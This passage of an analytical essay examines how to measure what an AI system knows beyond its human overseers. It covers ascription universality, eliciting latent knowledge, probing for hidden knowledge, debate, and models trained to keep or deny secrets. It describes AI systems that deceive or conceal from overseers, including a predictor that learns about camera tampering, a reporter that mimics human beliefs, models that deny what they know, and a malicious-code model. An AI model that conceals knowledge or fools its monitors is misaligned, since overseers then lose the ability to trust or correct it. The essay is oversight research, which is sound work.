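Christiano replied with an abstract counterexample, illustrated here with two software libraries. Suppose E knows that a firm will use library P and not library Q. The overseer and the system don't know this, but both know that repairs would cost 10 for P and nothing for Q. If the overseer considers the two libraries equally likely, it expects a cost of 5. E can't tell from this figure alone how much P would cost, but expects a cost of 10 after also learning the system's estimate for P. The weaker condition therefore fails as well, even though the system knows nothing that the overseer doesn't.

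People with different knowledge can therefore disagree about whether an overseer is universal. A company's engineers might reasonably conclude that their overseer is universal, while a user who knows other things might not. Christiano considers such disagreement normal for any product.

Christiano is more concerned about schemes that restrict what the people in an overseer see. Very complex inputs may make people behave badly, so he would show them only a smaller set of inputs. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see richer inputs, so the restricted overseer would lack that knowledge. It could be universal only from an impoverished viewpoint that lacks the same knowledge. Wei Dai objected that people should by default trust their own viewpoint over an impoverished one, and that Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise.

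Christiano answered with an example. Suppose you learn that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn out well. He thinks you should be fairly happy with this, even though the AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. But this is reassuring only if training doesn't push the AI's mistakes towards chemistry, as it may when the overseer can't recognise chemical mistakes. Christiano also conceded that the need for such statements was a sign that the definition was deficient, and he expected it to change. He thinks a better one would probably rely on justified belief, which he set aside at the start because he could not define it.

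### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that behaviour doesn't determine beliefs. He had shown that one can't in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by favouring simple explanations, and he thought the same problem arose for beliefs. For example, a chess program that keeps losing may be trying to win and misjudging the positions, or trying to lose and judging them well. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about how rational the program is. In Armstrong's view, the observer is then prescribing the program's beliefs instead of discovering them.

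Christiano's reply to another commenter also answers much of this. He doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system really believes, because the overseer has to dominate the beliefs ascribed to the system under every reasonable interpretation. An overseer of the chess program would have to dominate both the beliefs of a poor player and those of a skilled player trying to lose.

The difficulty is then to define "reasonable", for which Christiano gives examples but no criterion. If the standard is too loose, a procedure could look up the prime factors of a 600-digit number and ascribe them to a thermostat, and no ordinary overseer could dominate the thermostat. A standard too strict would miss things that a system really has worked out, such as what Alice and Bob are doing in the simulated room. One could limit a procedure's length and the computation it uses, much as V-information limits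 a predictor. But somebody would have to choose the limits, and whether an overseer passes might depend on that choice.

### Where the computation begins

Another problem is what to include in the computation. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, describes a training process that produces something like a lookup table, which stores an output for each input. The table doesn't search for harmful plans, so a reasonable procedure might not ascribe any to it. Its outputs could still be dangerous if the process that filled it in was planning harm, which could happen in distillation, where one system trains another to reproduce its behaviour.

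Hubinger doesn't think the definition is necessarily hard to repair. One could repair it by ascribing beliefs to a system partly by looking at the systems that helped create it. But this gives the overseer a much larger task, because training a network usually takes far more computation than using it once. An overseer that is slightly more powerful than the training process may have to be vastly more powerful than the finished network.

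### Two definitions that don't match

Hubinger also gives a different definition, in which a system is ascription universal if, relative to what we currently know, its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. A reader of his post could not see how this matched Christiano's definition, and gave the example of a streetlight that switches on when it gets dark. The light already conveys all the information in any beliefs that anyone could ascribe to it, so it seems to pass Hubinger's test, but it can't oversee anything.

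Hubinger's and Christiano's definitions describe different properties. Hubinger's compares a system's stated beliefs with its other beliefs, so it tests openness, and an ignorant system can pass. Christiano's compares an overseer with another computation. An overseer could dominate that computation and still withhold other things it knew.

The reader suggested that the two definitions are connected. If a system is open in Hubinger's sense, its explicit beliefs already contain everything useful that one could ascribe to it, so an overseer that understands those beliefs may be able to dominate it. But neither definition gives an overseer a way to confirm that a system is open.

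### Pass or fail

Dominance has to hold for every quantity and every nice property, so a single exception rules it out. An overseer that misses one malicious library fails, as does one that understands nothing. Hubinger's version is also pass or fail, and the Alignment Research Center piece on gliders discusses finding structure in a model but doesn't measure how far one set of beliefs falls short of another.

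If we measured how much more an AI system knows than its reviewers by the largest difference between the two sides of Christiano's equation, a skilled team of reviewers could score slightly worse than a team that never finds anything. Suppose the skilled team finds the malicious code in 90% of compromised libraries and never raises a false alarm. When the system knows that a library is compromised but the team has found nothing, X is 1 and the team's estimate is about 0.001, so the difference is 0.999. The other team always estimates 0.01, so its largest difference is 0.99.

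Multiplying each difference by the probability of its case gives a more sensible result. The largest weighted difference is about 0.001 for the skilled team and 0.01 for the team that finds nothing, a ratio of about one to ten. The ratio changes when costs are included. With the original costs in the patch decision, the system's knowledge is worth 1 unit per patch to the skilled team and 4.95 to the other, or about one to five.

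## Whether a trained network holds beliefs that can be compared

The figures of 1 and 4.95 units depend on the assumption that the system has an estimate of whether each library is compromised. One can stipulate this in an invented example, but a real system is a trained network, and nobody wrote a list of beliefs into its weights. When a language model processes a library's source code, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and transforms these layer by layer into a probability for every possible next token. None of these numbers is labeled as an estimate of whether the library is compromised.

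This suggests an objection to every comparison between a network's knowledge and a person's:

1. A definition of "knows more" needs a set of statements, possible worlds or credences for each party.
2. A trained network doesn't settle which set is its own.
3. So its informational advantage over an overseer is undefined.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If a man owns either three or four cars, he owns more than a neighbour who has two. Similarly, several sets of beliefs may fit a network, and it may still know more than its overseer under every one of them. The objection works only where the candidate sets give different results.

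### Comparing signals instead of beliefs

Some definitions don't require the network to have beliefs. Blackwell's order and the value of information require only the probability of each observation in each state of the world. An overseer can treat a network's answers as a signal and measure how much they improve a decision, just as one can with readings from a thermometer, which has no beliefs. Guo and colleagues did this with AI predictions of house prices.

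Choosing the signal is difficult. If a system always says "clean", its answers have no value to the overseer, whatever the system has noticed. If the signal is instead everything inside the network, its value is the full 4.95 units per patch. But the earliest layers contain little more than a copy of the input text, including the source code, so an ideal reader could find the malicious lines there even if the network never did.

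Mutual information has the same problem. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one part of a closed system. He imagines a computer in a shipping container that finds an object with a camera and records its position. Over many trials with the object in different places, the computer's memory has high mutual information with the position. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. The case therefore carries information about the object's position too, although it seems wrong to say the case knows where the object is.

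Another of Flint's examples is a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram. The computer is learning about itself, but the mutual information between an object and itself always equals the object's entropy, so drawing the diagram does not increase it. By this measure, a rock has perfect knowledge of itself. Flint concludes that knowledge requires information that is also useful and accessible.

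V-information deals with part of this, because marks that no available method can decode don't count as usable. But the result depends on whose methods count. The overseer's methods are the right ones for measuring what an overseer could gain, but measuring what the network knows requires working out what the rest of the network does with the information, which is close to working out what the network believes. Measures based on signals therefore avoid the objection when they are used to measure what a particular output is worth to an overseer, but not when they are used to measure what the network knows and isn't passing on.

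### What would count as a belief

Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Similarly, tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

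Researchers often test a model's knowledge by asking it to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may answer this correctly and then give Hamburg when the question is worded differently. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five stricter definitions from philosophy:

| Definition of knowledge | Version for a language model |
|---|---|
| True belief that coheres with other beliefs | The statement is true, and the model is confident of it and all its consequences, and of nothing that contradicts it |
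| Justified true belief | The statement is true, the model is confident of it, and people can partly interpret why |
| A basic state that has no further analysis | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| True belief that results from intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and only an aim at the truth makes the model confident of it |
| True belief that leads to correct predictions | The model probably has coherent true beliefs about the statement and its relevant consequences |

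Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and found that the two groups preferred different definitions.

Whether a system knows more than its overseer can depend on whether its answers must stay correct under rewording to count as knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system correctly completes 80 of 100 sentences about software libraries, but stays correct under rewording for only 55. An overseer gets 65 right by either standard. The system then knows more than the overseer if one wording is enough, but less if its answers must stay correct under rewording.

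An overseer might read a compromised library's code but miss the malicious lines. The code implies that the library is compromised, but she doesn't believe this. Under the definition that requires coherence, she therefore doesn't know what the code is, even if she can recite it. This understates her knowledge, which is the opposite of the error in epistemic logic.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They ask whether it has some internal way of marking sentences as true or false that it uses to decide what to output. People reveal their credences when they bet or when someone pays them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive payment. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

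- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, extends to combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it. If researchers switch the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

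A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may have no representation that meets the conditions well, and they think ascribing beliefs to such a model would not be very helpful.

Researchers tested a method that seemed to read off a model's beliefs with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Newer models and methods may do better, but part of the problem is general, because researchers can test accuracy only on statements whose truth they already know. Among those statements, the true ones are largely the same ones that are true and easy to check online, or that most Westerners believe, so a method that scores well may be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. Requiring coherence doesn't settle which property it detects, because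 many properties other than truth are roughly coherent too.

This ambiguity matters most where a system knows more than people do. Suppose one representation in a network tracks what is true and another tracks what experts believe. The two agree on every question that experts have answered correctly, and differ where the network knows something experts don't. A researcher who mistakes the second representation for the network's own beliefs will therefore find no informational advantage, however large the actual advantage is.

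The condition of use could help choose between the two representations. If altering the first makes the network worse at predicting events, and altering the second affects only its predictions of what experts will say, the first is the better candidate for a belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody has comprehensive tests of use, because researchers don't understand a model's overall algorithm well enough to say how its beliefs should affect its output.

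Uniformity is required partly for convenience, as its proponents acknowledge. A network that represents truth differently for statements about cities and statements about software is harder to read, but it may be just as well informed. Failing this condition is therefore weak evidence that the network knows less.

### From concepts to statements

Most of the comparisons require more than a correct list of the concepts in a network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete statement is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, aim to cause one, or suppose one for the sake of argument. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify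 propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be.

Chalmers proposes a "thought log", which would record a system's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, an entry might be a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win. A complete log may be impossible because beliefs, like known truths, multiply without end. He suggests recording only currently active attitudes, or only those that match a query.

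David Lewis posed a similar problem about people in 1974, when he asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the facts about a person's brain. Researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a network, but they lack a complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

According to Chalmers, most existing theories of what a state represents appeal to information, use or both. In information-based theories, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, which suits perception better than abstract concepts such as democracy. In use-based theories, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. These theories handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open.

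Without a finished theory, people can't yet say what a network believes, but it could still have definite beliefs. To show otherwise, a defender of the objection would have to argue that several sets of beliefs would remain equally good even under the best theory. The argument may also rule out definite beliefs in humans, because neurons don't carry labels either. Chalmers notes that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its design isn't built around them, and that humans may be such systems. However, people share a history and a way of life, which makes it easier for them to interpret one another than to interpret a network.

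A network's beliefs don't have to resemble sentences either. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, and one can describe the map's content as the set of possible worlds that fit it. Baltag and Smets's comparison of two parties needs only such sets. Chalmers extends the idea to "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have a goal of 70.

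What a network believes may depend partly on facts outside the network. On a popular view in philosophy, the word "water" refers to whatever liquid the speaker is in contact with, so two identical speakers on different planets could mean different things by it. Similarly, two copies of a network at different firms could have identical activations but hold beliefs about different libraries with the same name. Chalmers suggests either including such facts about the environment or replacing the name with a description.

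### The problem of translation

Even if a network represents a fact that its overseer doesn't know, the overseer still needs a way to obtain it in terms people can understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose forecasts look good. But some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts would look just as good.

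To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an additional part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only in cases that they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from these to harder ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

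- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

If the training answers contain no mistakes, the human simulator and the translator give the same answers, so they score the same. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better. For example, if people label 1,000 cases and miss tampering in ten of them, a human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but a translator that reports the tampering matches only 990.

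Better data reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then supply the true answers. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough human would also answer these cases correctly. AI tools could teach people more before they label the cases, but the predictor may have learned things that would take far more computation to make understandable to humans.

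The report also considers penalising complex reporters. This favours the translator only if translation is simpler than modelling how people reason, which a human simulator has to do. Translation becomes more complicated as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the complexity of human reasoning stays the same. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state without reporting what the state represents.

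Translation is hard partly because the predictor may divide up the world differently than people do. People think of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while a predictor might represent what is at every point in space. In that case, a translator can search the points for the diamond and see which human description fits. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where parts of the predictor's reasoning match no human concept and have no short explanation.

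"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for worst cases and rejects a training method as soon as it can describe a plausible situation in which the method would fail. Its argument therefore shows that good training scores don't guarantee a truthful reporter, but leaves open whether real training usually produces human simulators.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves the problem, but they think it is sometimes clear what the predictor knows. They informally count a system as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation is reliably correlated with the fact and the system performs better because of that correlation. This test would exclude the computer's case in Flint's container, since the marks on the case don't help the computer find anything, but it would include a predictor that forecasts the video correctly because it has represented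 the tampering.

The result of a measurement can also depend on the choice of reporter. In the patch example, a perfect translator would give the overseer the state of each library, information worth 4.95 units per patch. A human simulator would only repeat what the overseer already believes. Anyone who treated its answers as the network's beliefs would calculate the marginal value of the AI's information, v(A|H), as zero.

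### Words that a model is ready to say

Some recent evidence suggests that networks do single out part of what they represent. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the method the Jacobian lens. It has three steps:

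1. For a given layer, calculate how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at every later one.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for that layer.
3. Apply J to the activations h from a new text, and convert the result into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary.

In symbols, the scores are

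lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activations would, on average, dispose the model to say now or later. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from its effect in one particular text.

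When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, though neither was in the prompt or the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

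This result is relevant to the claim that the facts about a network don't determine which beliefs are its own. The model uses these representations to reason, so they do more than correlate with something in the world. They also seem to be in a common format that many parts of the network can read and write. Both properties make them better candidates for the model's own thoughts than arbitrary patterns that an outside observer can decode.

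But the lens produces words, not statements, so it doesn't make the distinctions that Chalmers draws. If "library" and "malicious" appear together, the model might believe that the library is malicious, believe that it isn't, or be considering whether to check. A score of 0.3 for "malicious" measures how strongly the model is disposed to use the word, not a 30% credence that the library is compromised. A word might also appear because the model is predicting what a human would say, so the lens doesn't by itself distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

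The method also misses much of what a network might know. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, though the paper describes extensions to longer words and phrases. A concept people have no words for could still be hard to recognise. Most of the model's features lie outside the space the lens identifies, so a skill that runs automatically might not show up there. Gurnee and colleagues add that a set of activations can be broken down into these word-related parts in more than one way, and that their limit on the number of parts is somewhat arbitrary.

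### Comparing without a single set of beliefs

One way to answer the objection is to calculate the advantage under every reasonable ascription and report the range. Suppose, with invented figures, that three ways of ascribing beliefs to the system in the patch example give these results:

| Source of the ascribed beliefs | What they reveal | Value to the overseer per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to direct questions | Nothing, since it always says "clean" | 0 |
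| The libraries it avoids in its own work | 75% of compromised libraries, with no false alarms | 2.45 |
| Its internal states | The condition of every library | 4.95 |

The range is 0 to 4.95 units. An overseer deciding whether to rely on the system's answers should look at the bottom of the range, and one worried about what the system might be concealing should look at the top. If the lowest figure were above zero, the system could add to what the overseer knows under every interpretation.

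This approach gives a range instead of a single figure, and many comparisons will not establish which side knows more. The range also depends on which ascriptions of belief count as reasonable, and Christiano gave no precise criterion for that.

A narrower approach compares the AI and its overseers only on stated questions, such as whether a software library sends passwords to an outside server. This requires an answer to each question, not a complete set of beliefs. Christiano and colleagues similarly limit their aim to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. Even an AI that represents the world as physical fields should be able to say whether a chair is the one that was there a minute ago or a replacement chosen to look the same.

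This approach misses everything nobody thought to ask about, including dangers for which the overseer has no concept. People who believed that bad air caused influenza could have asked whether the air at a party was bad, but not whether a virus was present. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit because they think answers to ordinary questions about whether people are safe may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. The choice of questions can still reverse a ranking, as it does with benchmarks. The overseer also has to know whether the answers come from a translator or a simulator.

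A measure can also compare abilities instead of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and an overseer can test the second directly. If a system finds malicious code in 95% of compromised libraries and a team of engineers finds it in 60%, with equally few false alarms, the system is better at this task whether or not it believes anything. This kind of test covers even skills that nobody can put into words.

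A test of ability measures performance under the conditions of the test. A system that performs badly may lack the skill or may be withholding it, so a low score doesn't establish that the system has no advantage over its overseers. Even when a system scores well, the test doesn't show what it has noticed on a particular occasion.

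## Measuring knowledge inside a model

A language model can answer a question wrongly while its internal states point to the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model knows using scorers, which are procedures that rate possible answers with information from the model. A scorer can draw on the model's output or on its internal states, so the same measure applies to both.

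### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

For a question q and a scorer S, the measure is

K(q, S) = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A tie between a right and a wrong answer adds nothing to K. The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question. It counts every way of naming the right answer, such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris", and compares these only with plausible wrong answers, such as other cities.

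An external scorer may use only the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, while an internal scorer may use any of the intermediate computations that produce those probabilities. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external scorer, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

Gekhman and colleagues give a real example from the model Gemma 2 9B. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Four scorers rated six candidate answers:

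| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Same, adjusted for length | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

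For the model's own check, the researchers show the model a candidate answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability of a "yes" response. The probe is a small classifier that they train to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct.

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K is 3/8. When the model checks the answers itself, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" and scores above the other three, while "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K is 1.

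A perfect K doesn't require sensible probabilities. The probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, but its K is still perfect because every wrong answer scores lower. K also depends on the list of candidates. If the list contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scorers would get a K of 1.

### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered four relations: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer from their dataset if the model had not produced it. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of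 its decisions by hand.

The probe was linear, meaning it multiplied each number in one layer's internal state by a fixed weight and added up the results. It beat all three external scorers for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external scorer's in relative terms, as when one K is 0.7 and the other is 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at checking proposed answers.

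On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions that also ruled out other wordings of the correct answer among the samples.

The probe was less useful for improving answers. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but only someone who already knows the answer can do that.

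The definition requires the internal scorer to beat every external scorer, but the study tried only three. The gap would shrink with a better external scorer and widen with a better internal one. The study also used only one phrasing of each question, to save computation.

### Larger models

These three models are old and, at 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), small by the standards of 2026. Later studies found that larger models also fail to produce many facts they have stored, although these studies measured behaviour instead of using probes.

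Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model, when shown the text that leads up to it in the original article, reproduces it in more than half of its graded attempts on at least one of two tasks. They count the fact as known only if the model passes four ordinary questions. Two of these reverse the fact's direction, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

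Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. But they could not directly recall 26–34% of them, and they could not recall 11–12% even when they reasoned at length before answering. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of unencoded facts from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

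Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one task to encode a fact but all four to know it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would encode 99% of facts and know 66%. Still, the encoding test seems to detect something real. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

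In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models of up to 72 billion parameters the first token of the right answer, which is often only part of a word. This hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them, 40–50% in all but the three least accurate models.

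A hint can also help someone guess an answer they never knew. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type that the model had given the same probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. But they rarely found the right opening without help, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't supply its first token.

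Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems hidden. If so, the amount of hidden knowledge depends partly on how well people question the model. The 40% gap may be larger or smaller in a frontier model, since neither study compares a probe with external scorers.

### Replacing the external scorers with an overseer

The definition compares a model with its own output, and *Inside-Out* doesn't apply it to overseers. One can extend it by replacing the external scorers with everything an overseer could use to rank answers. Call this collection O. It might include the model's answers, follow-up questions, reference books and the overseer's own expertise. If T is the internal scorer, the gap is then

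K(T) − max over S in O of K(S)

In the Volvo example, an overseer who sees only how often the model gives each answer has a K of about 3/8, so the gap is 5/8. The gap falls to 3/8 if the overseer can also ask the model to check each answer, and to zero if they can run the probe or know enough about buses to rank the answers themselves. It is negative if the overseer ranks answers better than the probe does.

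O should contain only methods that the overseer could choose without already knowing the answers, because among all possible rankings there is always a correct one. *Inside-Out* has a similar rule that researchers may not train scorers on the facts they are testing. The list of candidate answers also needs to change. *Inside-Out* drew its candidates from the model's own answers, so the list may omit mistakes that a person is likely to make but the model is not.

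The gap can be zero even when each side could help the other, as can the net lead in the value of information. For example, the overseer and the probe might each rank six of eight pairs correctly but make different mistakes.

The measure also ignores stakes. In the patch example, whether a library is compromised has one right and one wrong answer, so each library contributes a single pair. An overseer who always ranks "clean" first is right for 99% of libraries, which gives an average K of 0.99. A perfect scorer has a K of 1, so the gap is only 0.01, even though the information the overseer lacks is worth 4.95 units per patch.

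Adding a reporter to O would narrow the gap only if the reporter were a direct translator rather than a human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal diagrams to define when a system's answers are honest, and also warns that simulation is a natural result of training.

### Private information between two models

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) proposes a geometric measure of what one model can add to another. A model represents each possible output as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The arrows available to one model fill a subspace, just as the arrows we can draw on a sheet of paper fill a plane within a room. The standard for judging outputs is another arrow, w, of length 1. An output scores higher the further it extends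 in the direction of w.

A model's best score, K, is the length of the shadow that w casts on its subspace. (This K is unrelated to the share of pairs in *Inside-Out*.) The private information value, η, is the length of the part of w that the second model's subspace adds to the first's. If the first model has the higher score alone, pooling the two subspaces improves on it by

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

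Suppose K is 0.6:

| Private information, η | Gain from pooling, Δ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 |
| 0.8 | 0.400 |

A small amount of private information is therefore worth very little, because the gain grows with the square of η when η is small.

Young also works out a special case in which all the angles between the two subspaces equal θ, and w leans equally towards the matching directions in each. Here η = K × tan(θ/2), and Young writes that the gain grows without bound as θ approaches a right angle. This is wrong, because tan(θ/2) is only 1 at a right angle. Since w has a length of 1, the gain in this case can't exceed 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The claim also contradicts another result in the paper, that the squares of all the private information values add up to at most 1.

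Outside this special case, η may be a poor measure of how different two models are. Suppose the first model's subspace is a line running east and w points north-east, so K is about 0.71. If the second model has the same line, η is zero. If its line is turned one degree clockwise, the two lines together span the whole plane, so η jumps to 0.71 and the gain to 0.29. But making an arrow that points north from these two lines requires combining arrows about 57 times its length that almost cancel out. The formula does not penalize this, so two models that differ only through random variation in training could appear to gain a lot from being combined.

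The measure also assumes that scores are linear. A patch is good only if its logic is sound and its library is clean, but under a linear score, excellent logic can make up for a compromised library. Young acknowledges that real standards contain such conditions and argues that a linear score is a reasonable approximation for small changes around one good output.

Both models must have the same representation space. This is most plausible for two versions of one base model that were trained further in different ways. For other pairs, researchers must first align the two spaces, and the angles then depend partly on the alignment method. A human overseer has no subspace in either model, so the measure can't show how much more a system knows than a person, though it could compare the system with a weaker AI that helps to oversee it.

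Two copies of the same model have an η of zero, so Young concludes that a debate between them achieves no more than one model working alone. That conclusion assumes a judge who evaluates every output perfectly. Prover-estimator debate is for judges who can't do this. Such judges may learn something from an argument between two copies even though both copies know the same things.

Debaters may also keep their private information to themselves. In one of Young's models, each debater gets a bonus for pressing its own case instead of contributing to a joint answer. Suppose a joint answer is worth 10 and the result is worth 6 when both press their own case. If the bonus is above 4, neither contributes, and the debate loses the whole benefit of pooling information.

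### Models with planted secrets

It is hard to tell whether a failed attempt to extract knowledge from a model means that the method failed or that the model didn't know. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hold a secret that they chose. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, made three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word but never says it.
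- One follows an instruction that appears in its prompt in an encoded form, and won't reveal what the instruction is.
- One answers as if it knows whether the user is male or female, but denies knowing.

The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets in other tasks. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various methods. This setup imitates an overseer who is less capable than the system.

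The most effective methods didn't involve looking inside the model. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With such methods, the auditor correctly guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, although a random guess about gender would be right half the time. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

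Tools that read internal states also helped, but less. A model asked outright about its secret can refuse without using it, so the secret may not appear in its internal states at that moment. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, before the extra training. There the tools didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This shows that the tools were reading the planted secret and not just giving the auditor plausible guesses.

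Planted secrets can be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations about those secrets. This biased the models' internal states towards the secrets, and the internal tools worked too well on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. A secret that arises over long and varied training may be even harder to find.

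*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers had trained them to suppress information for reasons unrelated to the research. Chinese Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers selected 90 test questions from 960 that another language model, GPT-5.2, had generated, and collected more than 1,500 facts to score the answers against.

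Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: having the models continue plain text instead of a chat, showing them examples of truthful answers, and training them to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. No method eliminated false answers. Some of the remaining errors and omissions may reflect ignorance rather than concealment, because the facts came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the Qwen models may never have learned some of them.

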